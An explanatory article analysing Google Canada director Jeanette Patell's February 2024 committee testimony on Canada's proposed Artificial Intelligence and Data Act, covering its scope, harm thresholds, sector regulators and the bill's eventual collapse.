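# Jeanette Patell and Google's Position on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

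## Who is Jeanette Patell, and what law was she testifying about?

Jeanette Patell directs Google's work on government affairs and public policy in Canada. On 7 February 2024 she appeared before the House of Commons industry committee, which was studying a federal bill, Bill C-27. Speaking for the company rather than for herself, she told the committee how Google wanted the bill changed. The bill included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed law on commercial AI systems that Parliament never passed.

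### Career

According to *Jeanette Patell*, a short biography on the Ontario Chamber of Commerce's website, Patell began her career as a diplomat with Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. She served at the embassy in Washington and at Canada's mission to the European Union, where she ran campaigns against barriers to Canadian exports. She then led government affairs for General Electric Canada, working on economic, innovation and energy policy, before joining Google as head of government affairs and public policy for YouTube in Canada.

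Patell's background as a trade diplomat probably explains little about her later requests that Canada's AI rules fit with those of other countries, because the other three companies at the hearing asked for much the same thing.

Patell took over Google's Canadian policy team on an interim basis in September 2023, replacing Colin McKay, who was leaving after more than twelve years, as Patriquin (2023) reported in *Google Canada government relations head departs company*. Google was then negotiating with the federal government over the Online News Act, which makes large platforms pay for news they link to. Less than two weeks after she took over, the industry committee opened its study of Bill C-27. By the February hearing her title was simply "director". The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 047* (2026) confirms that she still held that title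 on 18 June 2026, when she testified about online fraud.

### What the Act would have done

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, contained three proposed laws: a new privacy act for business, an act setting up a tribunal for privacy appeals and penalties, and AIDA. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a guide for the Library of Parliament, says AIDA would have created common requirements across Canada for designing, developing and using AI systems, and prohibited some conduct that could seriously harm people. It would have applied only to private-sector trade between provinces or countries. It excluded government institutions and anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

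Most of the duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term the original bill left to later regulations to define. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants, a use the minister later proposed to list as high-impact, would first have had to assess whether its system met the definition and record its reasons. It would then have had to identify how the software might cause harm or produce "biased output", roughly meaning results that disadvantage people without justification on grounds such as race or sex. It would also have had to put safeguards in place, check that they worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system and its safeguards. If the software caused or was likely to cause material harm, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

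In late 2023, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that added general-purpose systems, which are designed for many uses, including some that their developers did not foresee. The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms into proposed AI*, a news report on the plan, gave ChatGPT as the example and said developers would have to assess the risks of such a product before launching it. With that addition, AIDA singled out two kinds of system. Companies offering or operating either kind would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and bias, and to test and monitor their systems, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing from the minister's department.

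The minister was responsible for enforcement and could demand a company's records, order an audit, or order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaches could bring heavy fines. The minister could also appoint an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. In the 2022 text, the Commissioner was a senior official who had only the powers the minister chose to delegate, which could not include making regulations. The 2023 amendments aimed to clarify and strengthen the role. By October 2024, the department described the Commissioner as a new regulator, and that year's federal budget had set aside $5.1 million to start up the office.

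### How far the bill got

The government introduced Bill C-27 in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. MPs approved it in principle and sent it to the industry committee on 24 April 2023. The committee began its study on 26 September, when Champagne outlined amendments the government was considering. Two days later, the committee passed a motion asking for the drafts. It received the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024).

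In his covering letter, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published with a guide to the changes, Champagne wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity. He also urged the committee to move quickly, arguing that failure to act would leave AI systems unregulated in Canada for many more years and that harms would be hard to undo once the technology had spread.

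So when Patell testified ten weeks later, there were in effect two versions of AIDA under discussion, the June 2022 text and the same text with amendments that the committee had received but not adopted. Witnesses switched between the two, sometimes within one answer, so a complaint about "the bill" can refer to either.

The committee finished hearing witnesses on 14 February 2024, a week after her appearance. According to Mondaq, it had held 31 meetings and heard 69 witnesses, 20 of them from industry, by that November. On 8 April it began clause-by-clause study, in which MPs debate each provision and vote on changes, and progress was very slow. Clause 2 contained the entire new privacy act, and AIDA was clause 39.

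The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that the committee was still on clause 2 on 26 September 2024. A dispute over the privacy tribunal was delaying the committee. Conservative MPs wanted to give the tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner, the existing federal watchdog. One of them, Rick Perkins, called the tribunal an added layer of bureaucracy in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 136* (2024). By November the committee had considered only eleven amendments, and on 21 November it confirmed that the study would stay paused until at least February 2025.

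It never resumed. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament, ending the session, at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explained that prorogation dissolves committees and kills every bill still before them. To revive such a bill, a government must start again from first reading.

Each side blamed the other for the delay. Champagne had accused the opposition of slowing the bill down. Perkins answered with a motion alleging that Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings, then withdrew it by unanimous consent. In *Bill C-27 awaits fate after Canada's prime minister resigns* (from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals), the commentator Karbaliotis thought stalling in committee had much more to do with the bill's failure than Trudeau's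 resignation did, and attributed the stalling to a wish to deny the government a "win". The law firm Gowling WLG also pointed to the bundling of AI with privacy. Its *Federal privacy reform* (2025) notes that MPs had discussed splitting the two without reaching agreement.

Nothing in the record suggests that the committee ever reached AIDA. A dispute over privacy enforcement held it up, so the Act's failure to pass is poor evidence that objections from Google or any other company prevailed. The government later introduced a separate privacy bill, C-36, which it presented as a cornerstone of its national AI strategy, according to *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, erodes federal privacy*, a critical statement from the civil liberties group CCLA.

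### The hearing of 7 February 2024

Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft shared the witness panel. The main source for what Patell said about AIDA is the official transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024).

Patell gave all of Google's testimony on AIDA, though two colleagues joined the hearing by video link. Will DeVries, a director on Google's privacy legal team, answered questions about privacy and a lawsuit over Chrome's incognito mode. When an MP asked whether AI rules should vary with the user's age, DeVries spoke about data use and left the AI bill to Patell. Tulsee Doshi, who headed product work on responsible AI, was the technical expert of the three. Patell tried to bring her in to discuss detecting and watermarking AI-generated images, but the sound failed, and Doshi never speaks in the transcript.

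Perkins opened the questioning by asking each company for a yes-or-no answer on whether it had been consulted before the government tabled the bill. The other three witnesses said no. Patell was slightly more guarded, saying, "To my knowledge, we were not consulted," possibly because she had taken over the policy team only in September 2023, fifteen months after the bill was tabled.

Perkins called the answers shocking, but they cover only the period before June 2022. All four companies had since made their views known, and Patell confirmed that Google had shared its concerns about the text. Champagne's letter does not contradict her, because the feedback he acknowledged had come in "since tabling". Large technology companies were not the only ones to make this complaint. OpenMedia, a Canadian group that campaigns for an open and affordable internet, made "Lack of Consultation" the first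 heading of its criticism of AIDA in its *Bill C-27 Submission* (2023).

### Her opening statement

Each company had five minutes for opening remarks, and Patell divided hers between the privacy act and AIDA. On privacy, she asked for clearer consent rules focused on more consequential activities, a consistent federal definition of "minors", and clearer protections for minors' rights and freedoms.

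Patell began her remarks on AIDA by accepting the case for a law, quoting her chief executive's line that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well." She described Google's work in Montreal and Toronto, its use of AI to forecast floods and improve breast cancer screening, and the internal AI principles it had followed since 2018. She then said there was no "one-size-fits-all approach" to a technology with so many forms and levels of risk. She asked that the law base a company's obligations on the size and likelihood of the harm in each use, and that it rely on widely accepted tools such as international standards, so that Canadian rules would work alongside those of other countries.

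She also wanted the framework to weigh the "opportunity costs" of not developing or deploying a system. If a rule delays a better cancer-screening tool, patients lose its benefits in the meantime, and in her view the law should count that loss. AIDA's duties, as Charland and colleagues describe them, dealt with harm and biased output and included no step for counting lost benefits. Patell did not explain who would weigh these losses or how, and no MP asked.

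The rest of the statement was hard to disagree with. The government already described AIDA as "risk-based", and according to Champagne's guide to the amendments, obligations would scale with the risk. Amazon and Microsoft each used part of their five minutes to attack the criminal penalties, and Meta used part of its time to attack the treatment of content moderation. In the statement, Patell named no provision of AIDA that Google wanted removed or rewritten. She discussed particular definitions and tests only when questioned.

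In her opening statement, Patell told MPs that Google would present its brief "shortly", and when Perkins asked the companies to share any wording they had for amendments, she replied, "Of course." No Google brief on Bill C-27 has been found, though the company may well have filed one. Without it, Google's position on AIDA has to be read from the transcript, where Patell's suggestions for changing the text are a few sentences long and include no draft wording.

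## Which AI systems did Google want the Act to cover?

Most of Patell's comments on AIDA's wording were about its scope. She wanted MPs to set a minimum level of harm that a risk had to reach before a company was required to act on it, and to include in the Act some factors for deciding which systems were high-impact.

### The minister's list

Instead of leaving "high-impact" for later regulations to define, Champagne's amendments put a list in the Act itself. A system would be high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within a listed class. The text that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published has seven classes:

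1. Decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal.
2. Decisions about whether to provide services to a person, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority.
3. Processing biometric information, such as facial data, to identify people (unless they consent to it as a way of confirming who they are) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. Moderating content on online communications platforms, including search engines and social media, and deciding which content gets priority.
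5. Health care and emergency services, except for medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates.
6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people in a case.
7. Helping police and other peace officers enforce the law.

This definition depends on what a system is for, not on how likely the system is to hurt anyone or how serious the harm would be.

Proposed section 36.1 let the cabinet add, change or delete a class or subclass by regulation. Before doing so, it had to consider the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, the economy and society, including on health, safety and human rights. It also had to consider how severe and extensive the impacts were, the social and economic circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

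But the criteria applied only to changes to the list. A company with a harmless product inside a listed class could not use them to have that product excluded. It could lobby the cabinet to exclude a subclass, which would take a new regulation. The Commissioner could ask for a company's assessment of whether its system was high-impact, and could disagree with it, but the answer would still depend on whether the use fell within a listed class.

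### A test of material harm

Under AIDA, harm meant hurting an individual physically or psychologically, damaging that person's property, or causing them an economic loss. The amendments did not change this definition. It set no minimum level of harm, which mattered because companies had to assess and reduce "risks of harm or biased output". A $30 loss would count as harm if, for example, a shopping assistant recommended the wrong printer cartridge and someone bought it.

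Patell's first complaint was that, although the definition mentioned psychological and economic harm, "there's no calibration for what harm is really defined as". She proposed a test of material harm, which would set the threshold for identifying and mitigating the risks of a particular use.

Patell was right about the definition, but her proposed harm threshold would only have reduced what a company already under the Act had to look for and fix. It would not have taken any system out of the Act, because the amended definition of a high-impact system does not mention harm. It would also have left the duties on biased output unchanged, since AIDA defined biased output separately and did not require the bias to cause any particular amount of harm. Patell did not say whether she wanted a threshold there too.

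Near the end of the hearing, the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull asked the companies whether the bill needed some threshold for harm. Patell agreed that it did, and suggested this might be "just an issue of clarification", because other parts of the bill already referred to "significant or material harm". A side-by-side reading mostly bears her out for the 2022 text. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, merged the original Act and the minister's changes into one document, which makes the relevant clauses easy to find:

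| What the clause did | 2022 text | With the minister's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Set out the Act's purposes (s. 4) | "serious harm" | unchanged |
| Made companies identify and reduce risks | "harm" | "harm" |
| Made companies report to the government | "material harm" (s. 12) | "serious harm" (ss. 8.2 and 11) |
| Let the minister order a system stopped (s. 17) | "serious risk of imminent harm" | "risk of imminent and serious harm" |
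| Let the minister publish a warning (s. 28) | "serious risk of imminent harm" | unchanged |
| Created an offence of releasing a harmful system (s. 39) | "serious" injury, "substantial" damage or loss | unchanged |

The original bill used "material harm" as the trigger for notifying the minister but did not define it. Blakes' *Federal government proposes new law* expected regulations to define the term, and section 36(e) let the cabinet make them. The minister's amendments deleted both clauses. By the time Patell testified, the reporting duties in the amended version referred to "serious harm" instead. "Significant harm" appears in neither version of AIDA. Patell may have meant "serious", or had the privacy half of Bill C-27 in mind.

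The table supports Patell's point that the wording was inconsistent, but it is weaker support for putting a threshold everywhere. The higher standards apply to drastic steps, such as shutting a system down or prosecuting someone, while the plain word "harm" appears where a company is still looking for risks. Patell asked for the same test for identifying risks and for mitigating them, but a company often cannot tell whether a risk is material until it has looked. A threshold makes more sense for mitigation, when the company already knows the risk and has to decide whether it is worth fixing.

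### Factors for deciding what is high-impact

Patell made her second request when asked how the companies would comply. She suggested adding "the severity and probability of harm, scale of use, nature of the harm" as factors in the definition of a high-impact system. She said these factors would guide regulators and give companies predictability while leaving room for the technology to change.

Most of this list came from the government. In March 2023 the department published a companion document explaining how it expected AIDA to work. *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (Sookman, 2023) lists the document's factors for classifying systems, which included the severity of potential harms, the scale of use, and the nature of harms that had already taken place. They also included whether people could reasonably opt out of a system, and whether there was evidence of risk to health,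 safety or human rights. The law firm BLG (2023) understood that the people responsible for a system would use these factors to decide whether it was high-impact. Eight months after the companion document was published, the minister proposed the list of classes instead.

Patell was therefore asking for something close to the government's earlier approach, with probability stated as a separate factor. She did not mention opting out, but she ended her list with "these types of things", so it was not meant to be complete. She did not say outright whether the factors should replace the seven classes or filter them, but her last answer on the subject combined use cases, factors and a harm test, which suggests a filter.

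Her claim that factors would make the Act more predictable is doubtful. With a list, a company can find out fairly quickly whether the Act covers its product. Severity and probability are matters of judgment, so two companies with similar products could honestly reach different answers. Factors would fit the duties to the danger better, which the companies wanted. But they also wanted clarity, which factors would reduce unless someone wrote detailed guidance on how to weigh them.

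### Two tools in a job interview

Software that ranks job applicants is high-impact under the minister's list because recruitment is in class 1. Patell's factors would very likely give the same result, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job, an employer may run thousands of applications through the software, and the minister's guide cites ample research showing that AI systems can pick up bias from historical data.

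Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services gave the committee a harder case. She said that employers also conduct interviews over video calls, and that the call software uses AI to find a face and perhaps blur the background. She argued that this was not a high-risk use.

It is less clear than Foster implied that the list would have covered background blur. The definition depended on *intended* uses, and the maker of an ordinary video-call product intends it for calls in general. Blurring a bookshelf is also hard to describe as a matter "relating to determinations in respect of employment". Class 3 probably would not apply either, since detecting a face is different from identifying the person. But if a company sold a platform specifically for job interviews, with the blur built in, recruitment would be one of the platform's intended uses, and the phrase "in matters relating to" is broad. A cautious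 lawyer might well advise treating the whole product as high-impact.

The company would then have to assess the product's possible adverse impacts before release, set up and test safeguards, build in features for human oversight, show that the product worked reliably, write a manual and keep records. Under Patell's factors, it could probably have avoided these duties for the blur, because any harm is unlikely and would probably be slight. Only the scale of use favors covering it.

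A factor test would make it easier to miss a problem nobody expected. Suppose the blur worked badly for candidates with darker skin, so that parts of their faces kept disappearing during interviews. A company that had already decided its tool was low-risk might never test for that. The list, however, would make more companies do unnecessary work. Which is worse depends on how much that work costs, and Patell gave no figures. Foster said some risk assessments cost millions of dollars but did not say how common those were.

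### The European exemption

The European Union had faced the same problem and compromised. Its AI Act also lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do something limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, or preparing material for a later assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

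The applicant-ranking tool would almost certainly stay high-risk in Europe, because ranking candidates normally means profiling them. The background blur would have a good claim to the exemption, if it were on the list at all.

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing model for what Patell seemed to want, a list with an exemption for low-risk systems. She did not mention it at the hearing. Negotiators had agreed on the text by then, but the European Parliament did not vote on it until March 2024. The EU Act became law later that year, and its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

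Champagne's amendments borrowed from the European law in several places, including its treatment of systems substantially modified after release, but they had no equivalent of Article 6(3). Adding one would have addressed much of Google's complaint while keeping the seven classes, and would have required companies to document their reasons. Patell did not say who should have to show that a system fell below her threshold.

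### Too broad or too narrow?

The government's answer to the complaint about low-risk systems was that its promise to scale duties with risk also applied within each class. A low-risk use would therefore need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort", according to the guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

The amendments only partly deliver this. Regulations could treat categories of system differently. Each company had to keep a written accountability framework setting out who was responsible for what, and could fit it to the size of its business and the risks involved. But the basic steps applied to every high-impact system. A company with very little to mitigate would still have to carry out the assessment, test its safeguards, write the manual and keep the records. The burden would depend on regulations that did not yet exist, so the government was asking companies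 to trust that it would be light. On this point, it is understandable that Patell wanted the threshold in the Act itself.

Critics outside the industry thought the Act covered too little. Each part of its definition of harm refers to "an individual", but a system that slightly worsened a whole neighbourhood's prospects, or degraded public debate, might cause no harm that any one person could identify. One witness told the committee that AIDA "lacks substance on bias, systemic harms, high impact systems", according to openparliament.ca. OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* compared the Act to an aircraft "thoroughly unfit to fly" and devoted one of its three sections of proposed changes to upholding human rights.

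The amendments partly addressed this criticism. The cabinet would have to consider effects on society when it changed the list, and the term "biased output" covered some discrimination against groups. But the definition of harm still covered only harm to individuals, so a company that found a risk to society had no clear duty to reduce it unless the risk also involved bias or harm to particular people.

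A material harm test would have widened that gap. Some harms are small for each person but large in total, such as when a pricing system overcharges a million customers by two dollars each. If the test were applied to each customer separately, the overcharge might never count as material. Scale of use, one of Patell's own factors, could fix this, but she proposed it for deciding which systems were high-impact and did not connect it to the harm test. Anyone drafting her proposal would have had to decide whether to add small losses together.

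### Google's own products

Google had a direct interest in how the classes were defined, because the amendments would have made the AI behind Google Search and, very probably, YouTube's recommendations high-impact by definition. Class 4 named search engines and also covered the ranking of content on online platforms.

In defending class 4, the minister's guide conceded that bias in these systems might have no immediate effect on a person's health, well-being or livelihood, but argued that the systems still shaped fairness and autonomy across society. It also warned that social media algorithms could harm children psychologically. The case for regulating search and feeds therefore relied more on effects across society than the case for regulating hiring software did, and a test of material harm to individuals would tend to exclude such effects. Patell's factors would have helped Google less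 here, since few systems have a larger scale of use than its search engine.

Google's other interest was Gemini, its generative AI tool, which fits the amended definition of a general-purpose system. According to The Logic's *Tech giants to Ottawa*, Google launched Gemini in Canada on Thursday, the day after the hearing and a year after its release almost everywhere else.

The duties for such systems were in some ways heavier than those for high-impact ones. The amendments required a developer to assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks and test its safeguards before release. The developer also had to make its best efforts to ensure that the public could identify the system's output as AI-generated, using free software if necessary. An outside assessor then had to check that the developer had complied, which the amendments did not require before the release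 of a high-impact system. If a later change altered the risks, the law would treat the result as a new system, so a major update to a chatbot could restart the process. Products already on the market, which would have included Gemini, would have until a date set by regulation to comply.

Patell's request for a harm threshold is most persuasive here. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so it could foreseeably cost someone a little money or cause mild distress in a great many ways. Without a threshold, a developer could not easily know when its assessment was finished.

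In the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Patell does not specifically address class 4 or the general-purpose provisions. Meta's Rachel Curran objected to class 4, saying that online harms legislation was the better place to deal with content, and said the general-purpose duties were poorly matched to risk. Amanda Craig of Microsoft also complained that the general-purpose definition was too broad. Patell said that Google shared "some of the concerns" others had raised, and later that she would "echo a lot of the comments" from the other companies. She made the second remark in a discussion of how to separate high-impact from low-impact systems, so it does not show that Google agreed with everything Meta wanted.

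Patell's opening statement hints at a position on the general-purpose duties. She asked for obligations tailored to "specific applications", and those duties applied before anyone had chosen a specific application. Google probably had a view on rules that covered its search engine and its new chatbot, and the promised brief may have set it out. But when Patell spoke to MPs, she asked for a higher threshold and a more selective definition, and did not ask them to remove either provision.

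## Who did Google want to set the rules, and how fast?

Patell wanted AIDA to supply a general framework and existing regulators to apply it in their own fields. She explained this most fully near the end of the hearing, when she said the Act should include a harm test and factors for high-impact systems, and that Parliament should then "enable and empower sectoral regulators to do what they do best". Companies would show they complied by following international standards.

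### How the sector model would work

Under the minister's amendments, a bank's use of AI to decide mortgage applications would probably have counted as deciding whether to provide a service, and the Commissioner could have checked whether the bank had assessed and reduced the risks. Under Patell's plan, a financial regulator would have done the checking, using the Act's definitions. She argued that such regulators already understand the risks and the companies in their sectors, and that "they know the questions to ask".

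This argument is reasonable for banks, but Parliament would still have had to decide which regulator was responsible for AI bias, and might have had to give it new powers. The main job of Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, is to keep banks sound, and a lending model can be good for a bank while treating some applicants unfairly. A separate agency enforces consumer rules.

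Hiring software is harder to assign to a regulator, because no federal regulator supervises recruitment tools and the provinces govern most workplaces. Chatbots are harder still, because the same product may be used in a bank, a clinic and a school. Three regulators could each supervise part of its use without anyone supervising the company that built it. Patell did not say who would be responsible for developers, a notable omission because Google is one.

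Patell also wanted a "coherent and consistent policy environment". When the Liberal MP Viviane Lapointe asked whether the bill would help define expectations for Google, Patell replied that the company needed more clarity about both the text and its application. Sector regulators know their fields, but they could make the rules less clear because they could interpret the same harm test differently. A company selling to all their sectors would then have to keep track of each interpretation.

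The minister's amendments already provided for some coordination between the Commissioner and other regulators. According to the guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the Commissioner was to be a "central hub" that supported other regulators. The Commissioner could share information with financial regulators and with the health and transport ministers. Eight federal bodies, including the Privacy Commissioner, the Competition Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission, could share information with the Commissioner. A proposed section 33.1 would have let the Commissioner enter into arrangements with any of them.

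The government and Google both expected sector regulators to be involved, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. The government wanted the Commissioner to investigate with help from sector regulators, while Patell wanted those regulators to apply the framework themselves. She did not mention the coordination provisions.

### The British example

Patell cited the United Kingdom in support of the sector model. When Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services suggested leaving complex health and financial uses to the regulators in those fields, Patell added that this was consistent with the British approach and that Canada might "take a cue" from it.

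The British government had set out its approach in a March 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply within their powers: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The paper created no AI regulator and proposed no general AI law for the time being. On 6 February 2024, the day before Patell testified, the government confirmed the plan and asked leading regulators to publish their own strategies by the end of April.

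The comparison therefore supports only half of Patell's proposal. She wanted sector regulators to work under a general AI law, while Britain was relying on them instead of passing one. Foster described the British position more exactly when she said that the UK was working sector by sector first, to find the gaps that a law might need to fill. Canada also differs constitutionally, because its provinces run most health care and regulate most employment. If the federal government left AI to sector regulators, the responsible regulator would often not be federal.

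Britain's approach has changed little since. The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Samir Chhabra, a director general in Canada's innovation department, still described the UK's approach as sector-specific before the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications.

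### Compliance through international standards

A standards body writes technical or organisational requirements, an auditor certifies that a company meets them, and regulators in several countries can then accept the same certificate as evidence. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI, including how it assigns responsibility for risks, assesses them and corrects problems. Patell named no particular standard, but she seems to have meant this kind of "widely accepted compliance tool".

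Such a certificate would save a company from proving the same thing again in every country. A regulator would learn less from it about a particular product. The certificate covers a company's process for managing AI, and a company with a well-documented process can still sell hiring software that marks down women. Regulators could reasonably treat standards as evidence that a company has done its job, but it would make much less sense to accept them in place of testing the software. Patell did not say how much weight a regulator should give them.

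Perkins asked how Canadian law could be interoperable with other countries' laws when those countries had no AI legislation. Meta's Rachel Curran answered that international talks were still under way, and that the minister's amendments would commit Canada to a position before the talks ended. Patell did not address the question.

The government also claimed to be pursuing interoperability. In its guide, it said the amendments brought the definition of an AI system closer to the one agreed at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and aligned several duties with the EU's AI Act. Amanda Craig of Microsoft replied, in effect, that this had not worked, citing a comparison by the law firm Osler with 11 examples of Canada going further than the EU.

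A Canadian rule that goes further than foreign rules is not always incompatible with them, though. A company that tests its product more thoroughly for Canada can usually use the same tests in Europe, but it spends more money. Rules conflict when two countries require different tests or define the regulated product differently. Patell identified no duty in AIDA that conflicted with a foreign one, so it is hard to tell whether Google's main worry was conflict or cost.

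### Where Google differed from the others

The four companies agreed on enough that MPs sometimes treated them as one witness. Their answers in the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology were not the same:

| Company | What to do with AIDA | Should Parliament move quickly? | Voluntary commitments it pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Amend it and empower sector regulators | Answered with a proverb | G7 code |
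| Amazon Web Services | Let sector regulators lead, with a general law as a backstop | Gave no clear yes | White House commitments |
| Meta | Keep something close to the 2022 text, with a harm threshold | Yes | White House commitments |
| Microsoft | Limit it to high-risk uses and rethink enforcement | Yes, with amendments | G7 code |

Foster had the strongest doubts about a horizontal law. She called trying to regulate AI in every sector through one statute "a bit of a fool's errand", but accepted that some backstop legislation would be needed. Patell agreed with her about the expertise of sector regulators but did not repeat the criticism, and a few minutes later said that some adjustments could make the bill "really workable".

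Curran thought the original 2022 bill was "quite good and quite workable" without some of the minister's amendments, because it left the details to regulations that could follow international developments. Patell expressed no such preference for the original bill. Some of what she wanted, such as factors for identifying a high-impact system, would have made the Act more detailed than the original.

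### Sexual deepfakes

The Conservative MP Ryan Williams asked whether AIDA or existing legislation would protect people from AI-generated fakes, mentioning recent images of Taylor Swift and the use of fake photos and videos in intimate partner violence. Patell said that she, like the others, saw "other vehicles" as appropriate for these "incredibly legitimate concerns", but she named no statute. Foster and Curran suggested amending the Criminal Code, and Craig suggested either that or the government's planned online harms bill.

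Patell spent the rest of her answer on Google's own rules. She said the company had a zero-tolerance policy on real and synthetic non-consensual images, offered tools to people who found such images of themselves, and banned the use of its generative tools to make sexually explicit content.

Patell was right that AIDA was a poor tool for punishing someone who makes a fake nude of a former partner, since it regulated businesses that supply and run AI systems. But the duties the minister proposed for general-purpose systems would have covered the design of the tools, making such images harder to produce or easier to recognise. Canada could have had both these duties and a criminal offence to deter people from sharing the images.

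The other legislative routes were also slow. Less than three weeks after the hearing, the government introduced its online harms bill, C-63, which included provisions on sexual deepfakes. It died in January 2025 along with Bill C-27. Foster had thought Canada could amend the criminal law "very quickly", but the government did not introduce a bill addressing such images, C-16, until December 2025, 22 months after the hearing. Chhabra told senators that C-16 was one piece of the puzzle but not sufficient.

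### Going fast or going far

On 5 February 2024, two days before the companies appeared, the committee heard from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible. According to the Conservative MP Bernard Généreux, Bengio told members to move Bill C-27 forward quickly because machines as smart as humans could be making decisions within a decade, or even two years. Turnbull similarly understood him to say that AI's benefits and risks were both growing exponentially and that Parliament needed to act quickly.

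Turnbull then asked each company whether it agreed that the government should act quickly, even if the bill needed some changes. Patell replied with the proverb that people who want to go fast should go alone and people who want to go far should go together. She said that Google wanted to "go far together" and that Canada should work with international partners "to get it right".

Patell did not say yes or no, but she leaned towards waiting. She also did not address Bengio's reason for hurrying, which was that very capable systems might arrive within a few years. If they might, it matters whether international agreement comes first, and Patell gave no estimate of when it would come. Foster, speaking for Amazon, called some of the existential risk "very theoretical", but Patell took no position on that.

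The minister, Champagne, had argued that delay would harm the economy as well as people. In his covering letter to the committee, he wrote that regulatory uncertainty would make Canada unattractive to investors and that Canadians would have difficulty trusting AI systems. Patell had asked MPs to consider the opportunity cost of not deploying AI. By the same logic, they should also consider what Canada would lose by not having a law, which she did not mention.

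There were better reasons for patience than the proverb. Canada is a small market, and some companies might launch products there late or not at all if its rules were unusual. Correcting a statute also takes years. But the government said in its companion document that it expected at least two years of work on regulations after AIDA passed and before it came into force. Parliament could therefore have passed the Act quickly and still left time to fit many of the details to what other countries did. Some features, such as the outside assessment of general-purpose systems, would have been harder to undo, but the choice between speed and cooperation was still less stark than Patell made it sound.

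Turnbull next asked how many of the companies had adopted Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, which the government had launched in September 2023. None said that it had. Patell said Google was focused on "international entities like the G7", where Canada was also helping to develop a code. This fits her general preference for common rules. Google may not have been rejecting the Canadian code, since Curran said Meta had asked to join it and been told it was only for Canadian companies. Both codes were voluntary, so neither would have been the legislation Bengio wanted.

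### "A rather clever way"

The sharpest challenge came near the end, from Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois. He said he was confused because the witnesses had agreed that AI needed regulation and that Canada should act quickly, but once the discussion turned to details, they found Bill C-27 inadequate and pointed to other laws. He listed the Canada Health Act, the Canada Elections Act, the federal privacy statute, the Criminal Code, the Copyright Act, the Patent Act, and measures on advertising to children.

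Garon said that changing all of these would mean endless legislative work, especially in a Parliament where no party had a majority, and would result in no regulation at all. If the government put every change into a single bill, he expected the companies to raise the same objections they had raised to C-27. He suspected that their position was partly motivated by public relations and strategy, and asked whether it was "a rather clever way of telling us that you don't want any regulation".

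Foster answered that the companies were not arguing for no regulation, and that existing legislation might let the government move faster. Garon asked whether Health Canada and the Chief Electoral Officer had the expertise. Foster thought they could understand the risks in their areas sooner than Parliament could pass the bill, write regulations and build the same knowledge elsewhere. Garon then asked each company for a written list of the statutes it wanted changed. Foster replied that some laws might need no amendment and that Garon was asking for "a significant undertaking".

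Patell did not respond, as the full exchange on openparliament.ca shows. Her silence means little, because Garon's follow-up questions were about what Foster had said, and the chair ended the exchange while Craig was still waiting to speak.

Garon's charge described what Patell had said unfairly in places. She had never agreed that speed was necessary. She had pointed to other laws only on sexual deepfakes, and she had suggested specific changes to AIDA that would have left it in force. Patell also did not follow Foster's line about the fool's errand, as a company that wanted no regulation could have done.

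Garon had a stronger case about the likely effect. Patell's sector regulators would have needed new powers, staff and perhaps amendments to their own statutes, which is much of the legislative work he was complaining about. International standards were still being written, and cooperation with partners had no deadline. Each request was reasonable, but together they would have postponed binding duties for years unless somebody set a timetable, and Patell did not propose one. Building on the arrangements already in the minister's amendments would have been quicker and a good reply to Garon. For example, the amendments could have required the Commissioner to delegate some fields to the regulators they named.

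### Canadian policy after Bill C-27

Brian Masse of the NDP warned at the hearing that without the bill, the country might wait more than five years for a law. Nearly three years later, Canada has no general AI law, and the government no longer seems to want one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, published in November 2026, describes a new approach with three parts: building computing capacity that Canada controls, legislating against specific harms, and forming coalitions with other countries.

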